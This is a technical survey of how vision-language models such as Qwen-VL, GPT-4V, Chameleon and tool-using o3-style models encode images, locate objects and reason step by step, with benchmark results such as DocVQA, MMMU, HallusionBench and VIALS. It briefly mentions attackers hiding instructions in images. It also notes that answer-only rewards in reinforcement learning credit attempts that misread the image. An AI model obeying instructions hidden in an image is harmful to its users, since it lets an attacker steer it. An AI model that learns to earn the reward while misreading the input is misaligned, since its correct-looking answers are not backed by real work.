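The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key then depends on the difference between their positions. If ω is 0.1, a query at position 5 turns by 0.5 radians and a key at position 2 turns by 0.2. Positions 105 and 102 give the same gap of 0.3, so the network can learn a relation such as "three places back" once and apply it at any position.

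Each pair rotates at its own speed ω. A fast pair changes noticeably from one position to the next but soon completes a full turn and repeats. A slow pair hardly changes between neighbouring positions but helps tell distant ones apart.

The image encoder rotates some pairs of vector components according to the patch's row and others according to its column. It has no table of positions to limit the size of the grid, so the method works for both receipts and posters.

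The language model needs a single way to encode position for words, images and video. Wang and colleagues introduced multimodal rotary position embedding, or M-RoPE, which gives every token three position numbers, for time, height and width. For text, all three numbers are the same, so the method is identical to ordinary rotary embedding. All the tokens of an image share one time number, while their height and width numbers give their row and column in the grid. In a video, the time number increases with each frame.

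Suppose three text tokens, at positions 0, 1 and 2, come before the scanned page in Qwen2-VL. All 2,240 visual tokens get the time number 3. Their height numbers run from 3 to 58 and their width numbers from 3 to 42. The next text token gets 59, one more than the highest number so far. If the model numbered the visual tokens one by one, that token would get 2,243. Wang and colleagues argue that the smaller numbers help the model handle sequences longer than those it trained on.

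#### Why Qwen3-VL interleaves the three codes

The first form of M-RoPE cut each query and key into three consecutive blocks, one for time, one for height and one for width. Rotation speeds differ along the vector, so each block got its own range of speeds. With twelve pairs in order from fast to slow, the assignment would be

T T T T H H H H W W W W

and time would have only the fast pairs, which are poor at separating moments that lie far apart. The Qwen team cites studies that found worse results on long videos because of this imbalance. Qwen3-VL deals the pairs out in turn:

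T H W T H W T H W T H W

Each of the three now has fast, medium and slow pairs. The reasoning is sound, but the ablation experiments in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* cover the encoder and DeepStack (described below), so they do not show how much the interleaving contributes.

Each version after Qwen2-VL changed the time code. Qwen2-VL counts frames, so the same clip gets different time numbers when sampled at one frame per second and at four. Qwen2.5-VL ties the numbers to actual seconds, but in a long video they become very large and widely spaced, and the model needs training clips at many frame rates to learn the scheme. Qwen3-VL instead writes the time into the sequence as text, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames, which takes a few more tokens.

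The Qwen team tested Qwen3-VL on long videos by inserting one conspicuous frame and asking a question about it. The largest model answered correctly every time for videos of up to 30 minutes and 99.5% of the time for videos of about two hours. Finding a frame that stands out is easier than following a sequence of events, so this is mainly evidence that the model can still find information anywhere in a long input.

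### Boxes and points written as text

Grounding means tying words to a place in the image. Qwen-VL does this by writing a box as a string of characters, with no special output layer. The string gives the coordinates of the box's top-left corner followed by those of its bottom-right corner. Marker tokens enclose the box and the phrase it belongs to. The same format works as input, so a user can ask about a region by giving its box.

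Qwen-VL and Qwen2-VL give coordinates in thousandths of the image's width and height. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model locates a giraffe's eyes at (176,106),(232,160), a box whose top-left corner is 17.6% of the way across the image and 10.6% of the way down. A single point needs only one pair of numbers. When Qwen2-VL operates a phone, it gives the point to tap in the same units.

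Qwen2.5-VL switched to giving coordinates in pixels of the input image, and Qwen3-VL switched back. For example, the total on the scanned page might lie between 700 and 980 pixels from the left edge and between 1,372 and 1,411 pixels from the top.

| Model | Scale | Box for the total |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, Qwen2-VL | Thousandths of width and height | 625, 875, 875, 900 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Pixels | 700, 1372, 980, 1411 |
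| Qwen3-VL | Thousandths of width and height | 625, 875, 875, 900 |

The argument for pixels was that relative coordinates don't show how large an object is. A box 100 thousandths wide could be 30 pixels across in one image and 400 in another. The Qwen team reasoned that the model would learn real scale from pixel coordinates. The argument for going back was that thousandths stay the same when the resolution changes. If someone scanned the page at twice the resolution, every number in the pixel row would double, while the other rows would not change. With relative coordinates, the receiving program also doesn't need the size of the image that reached the encoder. Some precision is lost, since one unit is 1.12 pixels across and 1.57 pixels down on this page, and about 4 pixels across on a photograph 4,000 pixels wide.

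Neither report compares the two scales with everything else equal, and other developers have not agreed on one. *PATIMT-Bench* (2025), a test of translating text within images, had to convert its box coordinates for each model because some models use fractions between 0 and 1, some use thousandths, and Qwen2.5-VL uses pixels.

Writing coordinates as text lets training use the ordinary next-token loss. That loss penalises a wrong digit without measuring how far the box is from the object, so the model needs many examples. In Qwen-VL's second training stage, about 21 million of the 77 million samples involved boxes and another 25 million involved reading text. Qwen2.5-VL's data cover more than 10,000 kinds of object and include requests for objects that don't exist and images with many copies of the same object. Qwen3-VL's training ends with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can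 check, including grounding.

Qwen2.5-VL can combine reading and pointing by converting a document page into HTML, with the coordinates of each paragraph, table, chart and formula written into the tags. A program that needs the total from an invoice can then get both the number and its location on the page.

Text coordinates may suit flat images better than three-dimensional scenes. *Qwen-3D* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2026) notes that an image's pixels give it a natural frame of reference, while the same chair can have different coordinates in two scans of a room. The paper's model, which builds on Qwen2.5-VL, extends the rotary codes to the three axes of the room and replaces written coordinates with a decoder that marks out the object directly. It beat the previous best model of its kind by 4 points at locating objects from descriptions. Qwen3-VL writes three-dimensional boxes as text,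 but from a single photograph, and its developers first converted all the training data to one virtual camera. This gives the coordinates a common frame of reference, which a scan made from many viewpoints lacks.

### DeepStack adds image features to the early layers

In LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, the language model receives an image once, as tokens from a single late level of the encoder, where fine detail may have faded. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder. A separate merger M for each level converts the features f to the language model's vector length, and the model adds the results to the outputs h of its first three layers:

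h′ₖ = hₖ + Mₖ(fₖ), for k = 1, 2, 3

The addition applies only at the positions of the visual tokens. The scanned page still takes up 1,715 positions, but four sets of 1,715 vectors now contribute to them.

The idea comes from *DeepStack* (2024), which feeds a low-resolution copy of the image to the input and adds tokens from a high-resolution copy at later layers. This gives the language model several times more visual tokens in a sequence of the same length. Qwen3-VL instead adds features from other depths of the encoder, without extra resolution. On DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned documents, DeepStack scored 11.0 points higher than LLaVA-1.5 with a language model of the same size.

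To measure DeepStack's effect, the Qwen team pretrained an internal language model with and without it on 200 billion tokens. With DeepStack, the average score on 11 tests rose from 74.7 to 76.0. The gains were larger on infographics (71.9 to 74.2) and scanned documents (89.5 to 91.1) than on everyday scenes (67.7 to 68.1), which fits the idea that the extra features carry fine detail. Scores on text in photographs did not improve (80.6 to 80.5).

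#### Input tokens or later entries?

In normal use every route carries the same image, so a higher average does not show which route an answer depends on. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, separated the routes by supplying two versions of a picture at once. They recoloured one object at a time from red to blue in 64 photographs, making 128 edits. They then supplied the recoloured version's features either only at the input or only at the later entries, and asked the model what colour the object was.

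In another experiment, they replaced one set of features with zeros and asked GQA questions about objects' attributes. GQA is the short-answer test about everyday scenes. The "original DeepStack" column shows results for the 2024 design with a 7-billion-parameter language model. All figures are percentages.

| | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Original DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed to blue, recoloured at the input only | 65 | 74 | 5 |
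| Answers that changed to blue, recoloured at the later entries only | 0 | 0 | 63 |
| GQA accuracy, all features | 72.5 | 72.8 | 79.5 |
| GQA accuracy, later entries set to zero | 72.2 | 71.9 | 77.9 |
| GQA accuracy, input set to zero | 54.5 | 67.6 | 76.1 |
| GQA accuracy, everything set to zero | 31.6 | 43.2 | 11.5 |

When the input tokens and the later entries disagree, Qwen3-VL follows the input tokens and the original DeepStack follows the later entries. With no image information, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered 43% of the questions correctly (last row), so many of them can be answered from the words alone.

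The later entries in Qwen3-VL do affect its answers, however. Du and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter model on drawings of striped shapes, with conflicting stripes at the later entries. The conflicting stripes switched 20% of the answers when the input came from a sharp image and 81% when it came from a slightly blurred one. The blur caused no errors when the two sources agreed, so ordinary accuracy scores would not have shown the change.

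Whether the later entries can make up for a bad input depends on the model. Strong blur at both entries lowered each Qwen model's score on the stripes by 50 points. Sharp features at the later entries alone restored 48 points in the 32-billion-parameter model but only 8 in the smaller one. On scanned documents, where one might expect the later entries to help most, they restored almost nothing in either model.

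That result may not contradict the gains on documents that the Qwen team measured, because the two experiments differ. The Qwen team trained one model with DeepStack and one without, while Du and colleagues altered the inputs of models that were already trained. DeepStack might improve what the rest of the network learns during training, or its features might help only when the input tokens are already good. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and the colour test covers only one kind of edit on 64 photographs.

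### Where text in an image reaches the language model

A vision-language model reads text in images without a separate program, so at some depth the information in visual tokens has to take a form the language model can use like words. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for that depth in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

One study compared photographs containing signs, labels or screens with copies that had the text painted out. For each layer, it recorded how the model's internal vectors differed between a photograph and its copy, then used principal component analysis to find the few directions that accounted for most of the difference. In one middle layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for 72.9% of it. The study then removed those directions from a layer while the model answered questions, and measured how much worse it read text.

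| Model | Layer where removal hurt most | Depth in the network | Loss in reading accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 18 | 50% | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 26 | 93% | 62.4 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 8 | 25% | 44.3 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2 | 6% | 75.3 |

Steinberg and Gal attribute the difference to DeepStack. Phi-4 and InternVL receive all their image information at the input and are most sensitive early on, while the Qwen models are most sensitive around the middle. The evidence is mixed. Qwen3-VL-2B also uses DeepStack but peaked near the end, and Qwen3-VL-4B peaked at 83% of its depth on a general text-reading benchmark but at 11% on infographics. DeepStack adds its last features after the third layer, so a peak at layer 18 is too late to mark where the image information arrives and more likely marks where the model uses it.

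The directions carried over between tests better than the depths did. Directions that Steinberg and Gal found on the photographs also impaired reading on the other two tests, which suggests that the models handle signs and documents through partly shared mechanisms.

Removing them also unexpectedly raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy at counting objects from 91.4% to 95.7%, while its score on spatial relations fell by 2 points. The 8-billion-parameter model also counted better, but its score on everyday scenes dropped from 72 to 58. Steinberg and Gal suggest that reading competes with other visual processing for space in the model's vectors. A way to switch off reading without harming other abilities would also defend against instructions that an attacker hides in a picture, but a 14-point loss on everyday scenes is a serious drawback.

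### Document and grounding scores from 2023 to 2025

DocVQA scores include partial credit for answers with small spelling errors. In the grounding tests, RefCOCO and its two variants, the model must draw a box around the object a phrase describes. The box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the one a person drew. For Qwen-VL and Qwen2-VL, the last column is the unweighted average of the eight published scores on the three datasets. For Qwen3-VL, it is the single average its developers report, which may weight the datasets differently.

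| Model | Date | DocVQA | RefCOCO tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL (7 billion parameters in the language model) | August 2023 | 65.1 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | September 2024 | 94.5 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | September 2024 | 96.5 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | November 2025 | 96.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | November 2025 | 97.1 | 91.9 |

Nearly all the progress on documents came between the first two rows, whose language models are about the same size. The image encoder shrank from 1.9 billion parameters to 675 million. Native resolution is the most obvious explanation, since a page that has lost most of its pixels is hard to read, but Qwen2-VL also had a better language model and far more training data, and no experiment separates the effects of these three changes. Grounding improved much less, probably because the objects in these photographs are mostly large enough to remain clear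 after resizing to 448 pixels.

By late 2025 the best models scored above 90 on DocVQA, so it no longer separated them well. In the Qwen team's own comparison from that time, the largest Qwen3-VL scored higher on it than GPT-5 (91.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (92.6). On a harder test, which requires reasoning about scientific charts, GPT-5 scored 81.1 and the version of Qwen3-VL that works through a problem before answering scored 66.1. On another hard test, which uses documents that run to dozens of pages, Qwen3-VL had the highest score in the comparison, 57.0.

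Alibaba followed Qwen3-VL with the natively trained Qwen3.5 and has since released models up to Qwen3.8. The later comparisons on counting and spatial relations include the Max version of Qwen3.8.

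## What GPT-4V could do, and how later models are trained on images and text together

GPT-4 could process images when OpenAI launched it in March 2023, but the feature was not yet available to the public. The launch page, *GPT‑4*, describes image input as a research preview that OpenAI was preparing with a single partner. On 25 September 2023, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* that Plus and Enterprise users would get image input within two weeks.

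OpenAI's list of work on GPT-4V, *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), has four entries: the GPT-4 report, a system card on safety, the ChatGPT announcement and a study by Microsoft researchers. OpenAI kept the architecture secret, so outsiders had to study the model by testing it.

### OpenAI's own tests

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives 34 exam results for GPT-4 with and without image input. Nine of the scores differed, and two of them were lower with images. On the quantitative part of the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, the score rose from 157 to 163 out of 170 with images. It also rose from 165 to 169 on the verbal part, which tests reading, so some of these changes are probably noise. Exams made up mostly of text are also a weak test of vision.

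OpenAI's results on standard vision benchmarks, which the data-labelling company Labelbox reproduces, are more informative. GPT-4 scored 77.2% on VQAv2 with no examples in the prompt, while Flamingo scored 67.6% with 32 examples. PaLI-17B, a Google model with training specific to the benchmark, scored 84.3%. On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, GPT-4 scored 78.0% and PaLI 71.8%. On AI2D, a test about school science diagrams, GPT-4 scored 78.2%, and the previous best was 42.1%.

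The GPT-4V system card mostly reports how often the model refused a request. OpenAI trained the model not to identify people in photographs. In internal tests it refused more than 98% of such requests, and its accuracy at naming people fell to 0%. It also refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and every request for an unsupported judgement about a person, such as guessing their personality type from a photo. When asked where a photograph was taken, it usually could not narrow the location down further than the city.

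Outside experts tested the model on scientific and medical images. It could extract complex information from specialised figures, but it sometimes merged two nearby labels into a nonexistent term. It also missed mathematical symbols and misread positions and colour codes. It misidentified fentanyl, carfentanil and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures, though it recognised some poisonous mushrooms.

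GPT-4V could answer the same question about a medical scan correctly once and incorrectly the next time. It could also confuse left and right. Doctors view a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the image is the patient's left. Experts reported examples of these errors but did not measure how often they occurred. OpenAI concluded that the model was not fit for any medical use.

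The largest trial before release was with Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind and partially sighted people. By September 2023, 16,000 of its users were requesting about 25,000 image descriptions a day. One tester said the model had "very confidently" described an item that was not on the menu. Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the model to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street.

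### The first outside tests

In *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023), Yang, Li and colleagues at Microsoft tried an early version of GPT-4V on a wide range of tasks. They chose their examples by hand, reported almost no scores, and cautioned that some results might depend on a carefully designed prompt. They tried to use images that were not online or that dated from after April 2023, to limit the risk that the model had memorised them.

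The study is better evidence of what GPT-4V could do than of how reliably it could do it. Given photographs of three receipts, the model found the tax on each one and added up the total correctly. It also worked out a bill from a photograph of two beers and a photograph of a menu. Most open models of the time accepted images and text only in a fixed arrangement. GPT-4V could also describe whatever a user had circled or marked with an arrow on an image. The early version named all eight celebrities in a collage, so the model's later refusals to identify people came from OpenAI's training and not from a lack of ability.

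GPT-4V counted unreliably. Shown 11 apples, it answered 12, and it answered 12 again when told to think step by step. When it counted row by row, it reached 11 but got two of the rows wrong. A more detailed instruction produced 15. It counted every row correctly only when the prompt also told it that it was an expert at counting, and one success in five attempts at one picture could be luck. It also drew inaccurate boxes around objects, particularly in crowded scenes. It misread a line chart of petrol prices under four different prompts and again when given one solved example, but answered correctly when given two.

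#### MMMU, a university-level exam

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) provided the quantitative results that the Microsoft study lacked. About 50 university students collected questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, including art, medicine and engineering. Removing the easiest tenth left 11,550 questions, 94% of them multiple choice. The images include charts, paintings, medical scans, sheet music and chemical structures.

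Some models in the study use the same language model as a text-only system given the same test, so comparing their scores indicates how much the images helped. All scores are percentages, and random guessing scored 23.9.

| Model with images | Score | Language model without images | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 55.7 | GPT-4 | 33.8 | 21.9 |
| BLIP-2 | 34.0 | FlanT5-XXL | 31.2 | 2.8 |
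| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.6 | Vicuna-13B | 31.0 | 2.6 |

Models can answer some MMMU questions from the text alone, and without images the three language models scored within 3 points of one another. With images, GPT-4V gained about eight times as much as the two open models, which scored barely higher than a system that never received the images. The comparison does not show whether GPT-4V extracted more from the images or reasoned better about what it extracted.

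GPT-4V's lead was largest on the easy questions, where it scored 76.1%, compared with 41.3% for the best open model in the comparison. On the hard questions it scored 31.2%, less than 2 points ahead of InstructBLIP. Experts examined 150 of GPT-4V's errors and attributed 35% to misperceiving the image, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. In one case of missing knowledge, GPT-4V identified the double circles in a computer science diagram but failed to interpret them as the mark of an accepting state.

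Ninety final-year students answered the 900 validation questions in their own subjects, with textbooks but no internet. Their scores ranged from 76.2% to 88.6%, and GPT-4V scored 56.8% on the same questions. By the end of 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored within the students' range.

#### HallusionBench, with altered images

A model that has learned a famous picture or a familiar fact in training can answer correctly without using the image. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests for this by altering images so that the right answer changes. It has 1,129 yes-or-no questions and 346 images, 181 of them edited by hand. One edited map swaps the positions of Delaware and Arizona, but GPT-4V still answered as if Delaware were the farthest north.

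The strictest score, question-pair accuracy, counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image. The scores in the table are percentages, and GPT-4 marked all the answers. Human markers gave GPT-4V a slightly higher question-pair score of 31.4%.

| Model | Question pairs | Altered images | All other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 28.8 | 37.7 | 75.6 |
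| Claude 3 | 21.8 | 41.4 | 55.2 |
| BLIP-2 (FlanT5) | 15.2 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10.6 | 29.8 | 49.7 |
| Random guessing | 15.6 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

GPT-4V's whole advantage came from the questions without altered images. On altered images it scored below Claude 3 and BLIP-2. Random yes-or-no answers should be right about half the time, so the 39.1% score for guessing is oddly low. Every model in the table scored below 50% on the altered images. A model that answers from memory would do this, because the alteration makes the remembered answer wrong.

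Memory explains only part of the problem. When Guan and colleagues sorted GPT-4V's failures, they attributed 22% to prior knowledge overriding the image and 46% to misreading the image, and left 32% as mixed or uncertain. LLaVA-1.5 also answered yes far too often, as the original LLaVA had.

### Training on images and text from early on

Flamingo, BLIP-2 and LLaVA all started from a language model already trained on text. Many later developers included images in the main training run instead. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) uses "early fusion" for training with images from the first step and "late fusion" for adding them after text-only pretraining. Other papers call early fusion "native" multimodal training.

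The argument for early fusion is that a finished language model has already organised its internal vectors around text, so image information has to fit that arrangement. A frozen image encoder cannot adapt to it. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes this as limiting what the model can learn across images and text in exchange for simpler training.

#### Feeding in patches directly

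The most radical design has no image encoder. A single trained matrix converts the pixel values of each patch into a vector the same length as the language model's word vectors, and the language model does all the visual processing. For patches 14 pixels square, with three color values per pixel, and word vectors of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has 588 × 4,096 entries, or about 2.4 million. By comparison, Qwen2-VL's image encoder has 675 million parameters.

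*More Than Seeing* (2026) describes training in which patch vectors and text tokens form one sequence and the model learns to predict the next token. The loss counts only the text tokens. A patch vector is a list of continuous values, not a vocabulary entry, so the model has no fixed set of options to choose from when predicting it.

An early example was Fuyu-8B, which the company Adept released in 2023. It scored 27.4% on MMMU, less than 2 points above what always choosing the most frequent answer would score. This is the result of only one small model, though, and most open models of the time did little better.

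#### Turning images into discrete tokens

Meta's Chameleon (2024) represents images with their own vocabulary of tokens. A separately trained tokeniser divides the image into small areas, computes a vector for each area, and replaces it with the nearest entry in a fixed list called a codebook. That entry's number becomes the token. *MoMa* (2024), which builds on Chameleon, reports that a 512 × 512-pixel image becomes 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries, or one token for every 16 × 16 pixels.

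Image and text tokens are then the same kind of object, so one transformer can predict both with one loss. This lets Chameleon generate images as well as text. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) describes how Chameleon generates 1,024 image tokens, which a decoder converts into pixels. Meta trained the model from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens of mixed text, images and code.

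This method loses detail. Each token is one of 8,192 entries and so carries at most 13 bits, which limits 1,024 tokens to 13,312 bits, or about 1.7 kilobytes. The uncompressed image takes up about 786 kilobytes. Much of that is redundant, but small print is unlikely to survive the compression.

#### Keeping the encoder and training it too

The third design keeps an image encoder but updates it with the error signal from the language task. Molmo and Qwen3-VL, for example, start from pretrained parts and then train the encoder together with the language model. Early fusion can also use an encoder, and the models in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* all use SigLIP 2.

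*EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes the evidence on whether to train a pretrained encoder further as mixed. In its own experiment, further training the encoder from Google's Gemma 4 greatly improved results on multimodal tasks. However, EmbeddingGemma 2 produces embeddings for search and comparison and does not write answers.

### What the developers disclose

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes a model "trained end-to-end across text, vision, and audio", in which one neural network processes all inputs and outputs. This means that no separate program converts the image into a written description for a text model, but it doesn't show whether the network receives patches, discrete tokens or the output of a built-in encoder.

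*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 4, Google's Gemini and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as early-fusion models. Qwen3.5 belongs in the same group, since Alibaba trained it on sequences that mix text, images and video. These descriptions show when images entered training but include much less about how each model encodes them. They also don't show how much of any model's ability comes from joint training, because each new model had more data and computation than the last.

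### Does joint training help?

*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compared several ways to add images to a language model in a controlled experiment. Each version started from a model pretrained on text and continued training on a mixture that was 70% text. The version without a vision encoder did worse on visual questions than one with a new encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model.

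A ready-made encoder, MetaCLIP, also did worse than the new one, mostly on reading text, interpreting charts and answering questions that depend on visual detail. MetaCLIP was trained contrastively, like CLIP, and the paper suggests that a language model already inclined to rely on text has difficulty reshaping MetaCLIP's features. When the language model was also trained from scratch, the two encoders did equally well. A ready-made encoder may therefore do worse mainly when images are added after the language model has been trained on text.

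Another version had no encoder but gave image tokens their own copies of the language model's first eight layers. It did about as well as the version with the new encoder. Giving images their own copies of all the layers worked worse, even though that version had 3.5 times as many parameters reserved for vision. Images seem to need some separate processing at the start, either in an encoder or in the language model's first layers.

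Adding images did little harm to the model's text abilities, which stayed within a point of a text-only control's. Joint training may even improve them. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports that models trained on images and text from the beginning became better at spatial reasoning in text-only tasks. These models could also learn from examples with images in the prompt. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* varied when images and text were combined in training, and found that combining them early strengthened visual learning and prevented what it calls "vision laziness".

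Starting from pretrained parts can still produce a very strong model. Qwen3-VL began this way, and its largest version beat GPT-5 on DocVQA in late 2025. Developers who reuse these parts also avoid pretraining a new language model, which early fusion requires.

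## How models reason about an image step by step and with tools

Flamingo, LLaVA and the early Qwen-VL models encode an image once and then write their answer. Zhou and colleagues link forgetting and hallucination to this design, because the encoder never processes the image again, no matter how long the answer gets. Developers responded first by training models to write out their reasoning, and later by giving them tools for going back to the image.

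### Written reasoning and checkable answers

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer, so later steps can use the partial results in the text. In the GPT-4V example with three receipts, the model can write down the tax on each one and then add the three numbers.

Step-by-step reasoning helps with some image tasks and harms others. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), a study of 22 models on 12 kinds of task, found that it worked for mathematics, science and questions about several images. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* tested 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks and found that step-by-step prompting consistently lowered their performance (Kancheti and Balasubramanian, 2026). When the researchers removed the image, models still described visual details that they could only have guessed from the question.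 Writing out steps helps with work that comes after reading the image, such as arithmetic. If the first step puts a cup on the wrong side of a plate, the later steps build on that mistake.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts. It suits questions whose answers a program can check, such as a value on a chart. In a common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt then gets a weight

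Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, r̄ is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct attempt has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in positively weighted attempts more likely and those in negatively weighted attempts less likely.

Training a model with a reward for its final answer doesn't require anyone to write worked solutions. But the reward depends only on that answer, so an attempt that misdescribes the image and still gets the right answer earns the same reward of 1 as an attempt that reads the image correctly.

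### Cropping and enlarging

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) distinguishes thinking about an image, where the model reasons only in text, from thinking with an image, where it also crops, highlights or draws on the picture as it reasons. OpenAI released two models that think with images, o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), they could crop, enlarge and rotate a user's picture while reasoning, without a separate vision model.

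To enlarge a detail, a model generates a request that specifies a region of the image. A program crops that region from the original file, and the model's encoder turns the crop into new visual tokens, which are added after the text generated so far. The model then continues with both views available. Enlarging spreads a small detail over more patches, though it adds no information to the original file. It can also recover detail that the model lost if the whole picture had to be shrunk to fit the input size.

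On V\*, a test of finding small details in large photographs, OpenAI's method reached 95.7%, which the company described as largely solving the benchmark. OpenAI also listed three weaknesses. The models made redundant tool calls, they could misread an image even after the right tool calls, and they could take different routes on repeated attempts at the same problem, some leading to wrong answers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3 and o4 mini AI models that think with images* quotes OpenAI as saying that it also used reinforcement learning to teach the models when to use tools. The article also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described seeing o3 make about 600 tool calls in a row on one hard problem.

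Open models followed within weeks. *DeepEyes* (2025) learned to zoom in on images through reinforcement learning alone, without prepared examples of reasoning to imitate. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes Thyme, which writes and runs code that manipulates the image, and DeepEyesV2, which adds search. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (2025) instead has the model generate new images as steps in solving a spatial problem.

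### Three attempts at one protein gel

In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis published complete records of models using tools on scientific images. One task in its *VIALS-AA* (2026) shows a gel on which an electric field has separated proteins. Small proteins travel farther, so a protein's height on the gel indicates its molecular weight, measured in kilodaltons (kDa). A "ladder" of proteins with known weights provides the scale. The model has to find spot 22 and estimate its weight range, which is 40–50 kDa.

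The image is only 412 × 409 pixels, and the spot is faint. A printed "22" sits above it, with an arrow pointing down to it.

GPT-6 Astra took six turns. It checked the size of the image, opened the image, made a copy four times as large, opened the copy and answered 40–50 kDa without drawing any lines or measuring anything.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached the same answer in 18 turns. It enlarged the gel, cropped the area around the spot, raised the contrast and measured the ladder bands. It then calculated the weight by interpolation, using the fact that the logarithm of the weight changes roughly in a straight line between two neighbouring bands:

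log M = log M₁ + (log M₂ − log M₁) × (y − y₁) / (y₂ − y₁)

Here y is the spot's height in the image, and M₁ and M₂ are the weights of the bands at heights y₁ and y₂. The calculation put the centre of the spot at 48.7 kDa, the tip of the arrow at 49.7 and the printed number at 53.0.

Grok 4.7 answered 50–70 kDa after 27 turns and 20 views of the image, with grids, thresholds and guide lines. In its last annotated view, it had circled the number and the tip of the arrow, and its answer cited both. It had apparently located the annotation instead of the protein spot. The label and the spot are 13 pixels apart, and the 50 kDa line runs between them, so careful measurement from the label gave the wrong range.

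### What tools add on 161 scientific images

The gel comes from VIALS (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 161 questions about gels, microscope images, plasmid maps and other pictures that biologists use at work. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists answered each one independently to confirm the reference answer. The researchers first gave models the image and the question with no tools, then ran the same models in a harness, a program that carries out a model's tool calls and returns the results. The scores below are average accuracy over three runs, in per cent, with the same harness throughout.

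| Model | No tools | With tools | Tokens used with tools, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4 | 65.8 | 139 |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9 | 64.2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5 | 60.7 | 432 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5 | 40.4 | 11 |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8 | 7.0 | 10 |

Tools more than doubled the scores of three models, so these models already had much of the necessary biological knowledge but had failed to read the picture correctly. Without tools, 83% to 93% of each model's errors came from misreading or misinterpreting the image, and the most common type for every model was miscounting or mismeasuring. However, GLM-4.6V did worse with tools. The harness also affected the results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.1 in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, using 40 times as many tokens.

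Artificial Analysis ran newer models on the same 161 tasks with its own harness. It also ran each task three times, but counted a task as solved only if all three answers were correct. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, solving 103 tasks (64%), and GPT-6 Astra solved 101.

More tool calls did not bring better answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, but they scored 60% and 59%. More capable models tended to make fewer calls. The gel task suggests why. Astra could read the spot from one enlargement, so further checks had little to add, while Grok's checks all relied on its earlier mistake about where the spot was. A model may also make many calls because it is already struggling with the task.

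The extra work still costs money. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $0.06 per task, and Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 61%, cost about thirty times as much. Grok 4.7 was the most expensive in the comparison, at $1.77.

### Solved once and solved every time

Artificial Analysis's rule is stricter than most benchmarks', and the choice changes the scores a great deal. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each run, and the runs are independent, then over three runs

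chance of at least one correct answer = 1 − (1 − p)³

chance of three correct answers = p³

If a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt, it has a 97% chance of being right at least once in three attempts and a 34% chance of being right all three times. A laboratory that can check every answer might care about the first number, but someone who will use a single answer unchecked needs the model to be right every time.

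A real model's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-6 Astra solved about three-quarters of the VIALS tasks at least once in three attempts and 63% all three times. If its chance had been the same on every task, it would have needed about a 37% chance per attempt to solve 75% of them at least once, and it would have solved only about 5% all three times. Most tasks must therefore have been ones that Astra almost always solved or almost always failed. Kimi K3.1 Pro also solved about three-quarters at least once, but only 45% all three times, so its right answers were much less dependable than Astra's. The two models would have looked equal if only the best of three attempts had counted.

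The models that Lau and colleagues tested without tools were less consistent still. The best of them solved about 40% of tasks at least once and under 17% every time. Their stated confidence was also a poor guide, since no model got more than 30% right even among answers it rated 4 or 5 out of 5.

### Where effort and tools help

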